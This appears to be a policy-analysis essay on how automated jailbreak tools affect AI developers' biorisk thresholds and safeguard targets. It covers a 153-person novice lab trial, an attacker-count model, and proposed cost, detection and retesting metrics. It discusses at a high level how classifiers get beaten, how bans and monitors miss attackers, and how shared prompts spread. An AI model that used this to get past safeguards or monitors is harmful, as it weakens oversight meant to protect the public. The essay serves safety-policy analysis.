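Automated jailbreaks reduce the skill needed to defeat safeguards, but they don't make the model any better at virology. OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best additional software available, so the result already reflects what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals. If somebody releases a jailbreak program after the test, the result stays the same, but many more people can reach the capability that OpenAI measured. They may reach slightly less of it, because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse.

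Access still matters a great deal to the first kind of threshold. In 2025, Anthropic explained why its lower weapons threshold didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders. It said the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model.

Both companies also measure a model's help against what was available at a fixed date. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes, as an example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore can't drop below the threshold just because competitors have released equally dangerous ones, whereas the severity scale's capability gain can fall to zero for that reason. The companies consider competitors' models later, when they choose their safeguards. Google DeepMind,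 for instance, may accept more risk if other public models are as capable and have few protections.

Anthropic's safeguard targets are more exposed to automation. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking", so that individuals and small teams don't become much more dangerous. For new weapons, the target is that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A small team with a good search program may be able to do what used to take a large staff, so the difference between these two targets could shrink even if the model doesn't change.

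Anthropic expects to meet the first target but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". Its firmer plan is to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers. Anyone with access to both systems can easily test this by attacking them in the same way. But UK AISI's automated attack has since beaten a version of the original classifiers. If attackers get better at beating the original, a new system can match its robustness and still provide less protection than the original did at first.

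### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on how much a model helps novices who have no safeguards to defeat. The study randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main laboratory techniques to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use the internet with language models blocked. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

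The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker gene, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main test was whether participants completed the middle three tasks, which together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

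| Completed | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell growth | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell growth, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The model group was 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The difference in cell growth was just short of statistical significance for the full groups (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended regularly (P = 0.025), but that comparison is weaker because it excludes people after random assignment.

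The models probably helped participants a little. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand, and estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Completion rates were also higher among people with models at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

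The trial was too small to settle the main question because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In effect, everyone in the model group had a perfect jailbreak, and 73 of the 77 still didn't complete the core tasks. This was partly because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Manual technique was probably another obstacle, since both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. A real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, which the trial provided.

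However, five people completed the core tasks without any AI, so lack of laboratory experience is not an obstacle for everyone, though it is for most people.

These results are weak evidence about cyberattacks, where the model can do the work itself, and about later models. A model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one obstacle these participants faced, though it might not help with their manual technique. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, and note that specialised biology models, more practised users and automated laboratory equipment could lead to larger effects. The trial also did not test people with more training. Most participants were undergraduates and 18% came from outside science and engineering, so many knew less than the science graduates in Anthropic's example.

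It's also unclear what result would have crossed a threshold. The group without models had roughly the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses as its baseline, but OpenAI gives no number for "meaningful" help. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the wording doesn't settle whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 5% can succeed, most novices will fail, but about 50 of every 1,000 who try will succeed.

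### From 10 people to 1,000

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out some attack with a model's help. Only 0.1% of them, or 10 people, can break the safeguard by hand. Then somebody publishes a tool that 10% of them, or 1,000 people, can run. The expected number of successful attackers is

people with harmful intent × share who get past the safeguard × share who keep their access × share who can do the rest

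| | By hand | With the tool | Tool users usually banned | Fewer can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the safeguard | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keep access long enough | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Can do the rest of the attack | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected successful attackers | 0.4 | 40 | 5 | 0.5 |

If nothing else changes, a hundred times as many people succeed. But a tool that searches for jailbreaks may send thousands of suspicious messages, so the company might ban 90% of the tool's users before they get what they need. That leaves 5 successful attackers. The people who can run the tool may also be less capable, on average, than the few who could manage without it. If only 0.5% of them can complete the rest of the attack, the expected number of successful attackers falls to 0.5, almost the same as before the tool.

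That last assumption could easily be wrong. The red teamers in Scale AI's study were good at jailbreaking but had no technical training in biosecurity. The tool might mainly help people in the opposite position, such as biologists who never learned to jailbreak, which would raise the share who can do the rest.

Bans also protect much less if one of the 100 people who still have access in the last column posts a finished prompt that the company fails to block. All 10,000 people can then paste it in, and perhaps 80% keep their access because they send so few messages. Even if only 0.5% of those can do the rest, the expected number who succeed is 10,000 × 80% × 0.5% = 40.

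Some of these attacks would have succeeded without the model. Suppose that 5% of attackers can do the rest with the model and 4% could carry out the whole attack without it. Then 4 of the 5 successful attackers in the third column would have succeeded anyway, so the model's uplift is one additional successful attacker.

Nobody has measured most of the inputs:

- how many people have harmful intent and would keep trying;
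- what share of them could break a given safeguard by hand, or run a given tool;
- how often real attackers lose their accounts before they get what they need;
- whether the people who can get past the safeguard are the same ones who can do the rest.

The novice trial offers a rough comparison for the last stage, but its participants were paid volunteers who had a laboratory and didn't need to hide their work. UK AISI ran its automated attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, so that experiment can't provide the detection rate. A developer can still vary the unknown inputs to see which ones affect the decision. Depending on those inputs, a hundredfold increase in the number of people who can jailbreak the model could increase successful attacks a hundredfold or hardly at all.

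### What could replace the skill label

For safeguards, developers could replace "resists novices" or "resists experts" with quantities that evaluators can measure or at least check.

The simplest measures are the money and the number of queries an attack takes. A company might promise that a universal jailbreak costs at least $10,000 to find with published tools. This would make automated and human attacks easier to compare, since both cost money. But if the price of computing halves every year, a $10,000 attack costs $1,250 after three years. Falling prices don't change the number of queries, but a better search algorithm reduces both. Neither measure includes the months that specialists may have spent building the program, and neither a high price nor a high query count stops an attacker who has plenty of money.

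Detection is another candidate, and OpenAI already treats it separately. A developer can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitors catch malicious users before they do too much harm, or that only trusted people have access. But monitoring can't protect open models, and it has trouble picking out rare attackers. If 10,000 of a service's 100 million users are attackers, a monitor that flags all of them and only one in 10,000 of the other users will flag about as many innocent users as attackers. Testers may also behave differently from criminals, who can spread their queries over many accounts.

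A company could instead estimate when a public tool will defeat the safeguard. That date matters most to a developer worried about large numbers of unskilled attackers. When OpenAI accepts a risk, its rules already call for it to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold", and the release of such a tool could be one of them. The estimate would be unreliable, though. Before the novice trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. Attackers may also have a private tool long before anyone publishes one.

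Tests with the best available attacker model would require less forecasting. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. As part of its plan for highly automated AI research, Anthropic aims for its own red team to find jailbreaks better than all its bounty participants combined. However, "available" is hard to define. A company's private attacker model, such as GPT-Red, may be far stronger than anything criminals can download, so testing with it would exaggerate the threat from the public, while testing only with public models would underestimate the threat from a state. It seems best to run both tests and report the results separately, although a company can't normally use its rivals' private models.

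Setting dates for retesting would limit how long these results stay in use. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Google DeepMind decides whether a later version needs a full reassessment mainly by checking whether the model has become more capable, though it may also test more often if progress is fast. That rule could miss a model that hasn't changed but has become easier to jailbreak because of a stronger attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting in that case. Frequent tests can also be rushed. After once finishing its evaluations three days past a three-month deadline, Anthropic (2026) extended the interval to six months to avoid lower-quality work. A fixed interval can also be too long, because a new tool may appear the day after a test.

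### The case for keeping skill categories

None of these measures shows who could carry out the attack once the safeguard is gone. A jailbreak might cost $300 and still be nearly useless to someone who can't keep cells alive. The novice trial measured this kind of obstacle, and expressing its result in queries would have made little sense. Skill categories are still the most natural choice for thresholds about what a model helps people do.

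Thresholds defined by the attacker's skill separate dangers that call for different responses. If a model helps novices make known weapons, the number of possible attackers grows, and identity checks or controls on materials may help. If it helps experts invent new weapons, there may be only a handful of attackers, but defenders may have no vaccine or detector ready. A single price for a jailbreak would not show which of these dangers the jailbreak poses.

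Skill categories are also easier for officials and the public to understand than success rates against a particular classifier, but this is an advantage only if the company defines the categories. "Novice" would mean more if OpenAI stated a novice's training, time and equipment, and what share of novices must succeed before a model counts as High.

Attacker skill is less suited to defining safeguard targets, because the skill an attack requires can change overnight when someone publishes a program that automates it. A developer could keep "novices" in the threshold but write the safeguard target differently. For example, it could commit that fewer than 1% of attackers with ordinary accounts, the strongest public attack program and a $10,000 budget will obtain a working universal jailbreak before losing access. It would retest this every three months and whenever a stronger program came out.
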